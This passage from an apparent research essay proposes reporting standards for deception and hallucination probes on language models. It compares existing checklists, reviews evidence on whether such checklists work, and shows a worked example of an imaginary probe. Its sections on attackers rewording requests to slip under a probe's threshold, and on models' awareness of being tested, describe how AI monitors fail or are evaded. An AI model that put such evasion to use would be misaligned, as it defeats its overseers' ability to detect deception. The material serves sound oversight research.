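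Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, which come from three faults: test data that influence training, inputs the model should not have, and test data that don't represent the cases the claim is about. Choosing a probe's layer by its test score lets test data influence the detector. Leaving out hard cases makes the test data unrepresentative, as in Kapoor and Narayanan's example of an autism study that excluded borderline patients. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly kept only answers that a judge had rated clearly deceptive or clearly honest.

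To prevent leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, in which authors justify every input. Justifying the inputs is too easy for a probe, because authors can cover the whole activation vector at once by saying that a monitor will have the activations in use. But activations also carry information about length, topic and source, and that justification doesn't require authors to test for these shortcuts. Kapoor and Narayanan say the sheet would have detected the leakage in all four civil war papers, but they already knew what the errors were.

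*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. Its 32 items include how annotators produced the labels, how the authors chose the model and its settings, whether the baselines are appropriate, and how uncertain the results are. They also include a script that reproduces every result.

REFORMS is meant for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. It excludes research on machine-learning methods, which includes most detector papers, though Kapoor and colleagues think parts of it could still be useful for them. It also allows researchers to describe fully how they labeled hallucinations, for example with a cut-off of 0.3 on word overlap, without checking whether the labels are right.

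### Standards for medical tests and hallucination benchmarks

A medical test is a closer parallel to a probe, because both give a score, need a cut-off, and have to be compared with a reference standard that may itself be wrong. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended STARD, an older medical standard, to tests that use AI. More than 240 people took part in developing the extension, which added or changed 18 items.

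STARD-AI requires authors to define each cut-off, justify it, and state whether they chose it in advance. They must also tabulate test results against true conditions, so that readers can calculate the catch rate and the false alarm rate. They must report which other illnesses were found among people without the target condition. For a deception probe, the equivalent is the mix of honest replies in the test, from ordinary answers to hard cases like the truthful Boeing spokesperson. STARD-AI has no items specific to activations, such as which layers were tried or whether the model wrote the text.

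The criteria in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, which appeared at the ACL language-technology conference in July 2026, apply to datasets. A good benchmark should have:

- hallucinations that arose naturally
- test labels checked by people
- long source texts
- training labels with realistic errors
- both contradictions of the source and claims it doesn't support
- answers from several models
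- several subject areas

None of the 23 benchmarks in the comparison meets all seven criteria. The case for testing on natural hallucinations is strong, because a fine-tuned text classifier reached an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval's planted errors but only 66% to 69% on two datasets of natural ones.

Natural text isn't enough for a probe, however, because a model other than the one being probed may have written it. The paper's own dataset, TRIVIA+, meets all seven criteria and contains answers from Gemma-7b, Mixtral 8x7b and a commercial model that the researchers can't name for legal reasons. Outsiders can't extract activations from an unnamed model, so they can only probe its answers using another model's activations. The researchers also kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer had a word-overlap score below 0.1. Word overlap penalizes long answers, so this filter may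 select long answers as well as wrong ones.

The table compares these standards with the nine items.

| Item | Model info sheet | REFORMS | STARD-AI | Benchmark criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | no | data source only | data source only | natural text, from any model |
| Label audit | no | labeling process | annotators and reference standard | labels checked by people |
| Text-only baseline | no | "appropriate" baselines | no | no |
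| Datasets held out | representative test data | external validity | how external data differ | several subject areas |
| Settings | no selection on test data | selection and tuning | development process | no |
| Threshold and catch rate | no | no | yes | no |
| Intervals | no | yes | yes | no |
| Several probed models | no | no | no | no |
| Release | no | data, code and script | statement of availability | no |

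The tenth and last item, the test's intended use, comes from STARD-AI rather than from the failures. A paper should state which use its results support because, as Cooney and colleagues note, a lie detector that only assists auditors doesn't need to be as reliable as one used to argue that a model has no hidden goal.

### Do checklists improve reporting?

The best evidence on reporting checklists comes from medicine and biology, and it is discouraging. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For a random half of the manuscripts, the journal asked for a completed checklist based on a reporting guideline. No accepted paper in either group met the whole guideline. Of its 38 subitems, only the description of animal husbandry improved, from 52%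 to 74% of papers. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

Asking peer reviewers to check for missing information may not help either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* describes two randomized trials with 421 manuscripts, in which asking reviewers to check particular items made no measurable difference to how complete the reporting was.

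Mandatory checklists have done slightly better, though the evidence is weaker. The journal *Radiology* made them compulsory in 2016. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) compared 39 of the journal's diagnostic studies from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median number of STARD items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29. *STARD 2015* reports a similar average gain, 1.4 items, for the standard's first version. The share of papers with a patient flow diagram rose from 38% to 96%, but the share with a table of test results against true conditions, which matters most for a detector, rose only from 5% to 11%. The study had no comparison journal, so some of the change may have other causes.

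About half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with code and data, according to Kapoor and colleagues, and more than 75% did after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019. The checklist was one of several measures in the same program, so we can't attribute the whole increase to it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 34% of respondents found the checklist answers useful for evaluating a submission. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but that papers with only "yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend would predict, possibly because some authors ticked every box without reading the questions.

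More recent forms show the same carelessness. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the checklists of 3,214 papers from the EMNLP 2025 conference. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or at most ten words long. Word count is a crude measure, since a short explanation can be complete. Contradictions are clearer evidence. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers, or 15.5%, authors answered that a whole part of the checklist did not apply and then answered "yes" to a question within it. (The abstract gives 6%, which doesn't match these counts.)

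One team that filled in *The STARD-AI checklist* for a test based on acoustic features left nine entries blank, including sample size and the availability of data and code.

A new form with ten boxes would therefore probably change little by itself. Conferences could instead require a file with each reply's score, label and dataset, plus the calibration scores. A short script could recompute the AUROC for each dataset, the catch rate at any false alarm rate, and the confidence intervals. No trial has tested this approach for detectors, but it depends less on how carefully authors fill in a form. The file should be public when the paper appears. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of those authors did not share it.

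### Cost, privacy and attackers

Most of the standard is easy to meet. At three minutes per reply, one person can audit 200 labels in ten hours, and refitting linear probes for each held-out dataset takes little computing time once the activations are stored. The storage needed depends on which activations researchers keep. Storing one averaged vector for each of 10,000 replies takes 164 megabytes if each vector has 8,192 numbers at two bytes per number. If the replies are 200 tokens long, storing a vector for every token at all 80 layers takes 2.6 terabytes. Authors can reasonably release only the averaged vectors at the layers they discuss. Running several large models takes more computing, so a small team might test only two or three and limit its claims to those.

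Privacy is a more serious objection, because the most relevant test data are often users' conversations. Releasing the activations without the text would not fully protect users. Fomin's classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from its activations 89% of the time, so activations retain information about the text. Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing a synthetic imitation of private data. That would let outsiders run the code, but synthetic conversations may differ in style from real ones, which can change a probe's score. A company could instead release the scores and labels for its private data, without the text, along with a full package for a public dataset.

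A published evaluation can also help attackers. They can use a table of catch rates by attack type to choose where to start, though they could learn much of the same by trying attacks. Publishing the exact weights and threshold is more dangerous, because an attacker who also has the model can keep rewording a request until its score falls below the threshold. Companies have good reason to withhold the weights and threshold of a probe in use. They can still publish its error rates and release the weights of a probe trained the same way on an open model. An outside evaluator could check the withheld parts.

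### Probe evidence in system cards

AI companies describe the safety tests of new models in system cards, some of which now include evidence from the model's internal states. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has sections on suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and on estimating awareness that it doesn't put into words. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on "white-box" evidence, meaning evidence from inside the model.

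The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a figure that readers can compare with the standard. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to something it did. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic produced the figure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more counts as a connection.

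This result meets three of the ten items, because the probed models produced the behavior themselves, one cut-off applies to whole transcripts, and the comparison covers several models. The post quotes no catch rate or false alarm rate for the method, and without them the percentages are hard to interpret. If the method catches a share c of the aware transcripts and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

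share flagged = c × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true share of aware transcripts. Suppose c is 80%. If f is 10%, the true shares for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5 are 47% and 31%. If f is 30%, they are 26% and 4%. The ranking stays the same, but the difference could be moderate or enormous. It could also disappear if the method's error rates differ between models.

The post's main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness of testing changes the model's behavior. One way to estimate this is to repeat the audits while suppressing the model's representations of being tested, as in the Opus 4.6 card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

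Reports on safeguards that block users should include the same error rates. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. These comparisons don't include a rate that readers can check. The research papers on probes at Google and Anthropic are more informative because they report error rates or the share of real traffic that the probes flagged.

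### A completed example

The entries below are for an imaginary deception probe.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | First check on a chat assistant's replies, with a language-model judge reviewing every alarm |
| Texts | 1,200 lies and 2,400 honest replies in six datasets, all written by the probed model |
| Label audit | 14 of 200 random labels wrong (7%, interval 4% to 11%) |
| Text-only baseline | AUROC 0.76 on held-out datasets, or 0.82 with activations added |
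| Held-out datasets | Mean AUROC 0.81, lowest 0.58 on sandbagging; 0.97 with a random split |
| Settings | 240 configurations (20 layers, 3 token rules, 4 penalties), compared only on training datasets |
| Threshold | 99th percentile of the average scores of 5,000 ordinary replies; on held-out datasets, flags 312 lies (26%) and 72 honest replies (3%) |
| Catch rate at fixed false alarm rates | 14% at 1%, 34% at 5% |
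| Intervals | Catch rate at the chosen threshold 24% to 29% when resampling replies, 11% to 43% when resampling datasets |
| Models | Mean held-out AUROC of 0.81, 0.77 and 0.62 on three models |
| Release | Code, scores, labels and averaged activations; 150 prompts about weapons withheld |

A typical paper on this probe might report only the 0.97. The label audit makes that figure suspicious, because a perfect lie detector would score about 0.93 if 7% of the labels in each class were wrong at random. The probe has probably learned some feature of the datasets that also predicts the incorrect labels in them. The wider interval is the better guide to performance on a new kind of lie because it accounts for differences between datasets.

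At the chosen threshold, the probe flags three times as many honest replies as intended. In a million replies that include 100 lies, it would catch about 26 lies and raise about 30,000 false alarms. The judge could dismiss most of the false alarms, but the probe would not pass it the other 74 lies, so the probe is unsuitable for its intended use.
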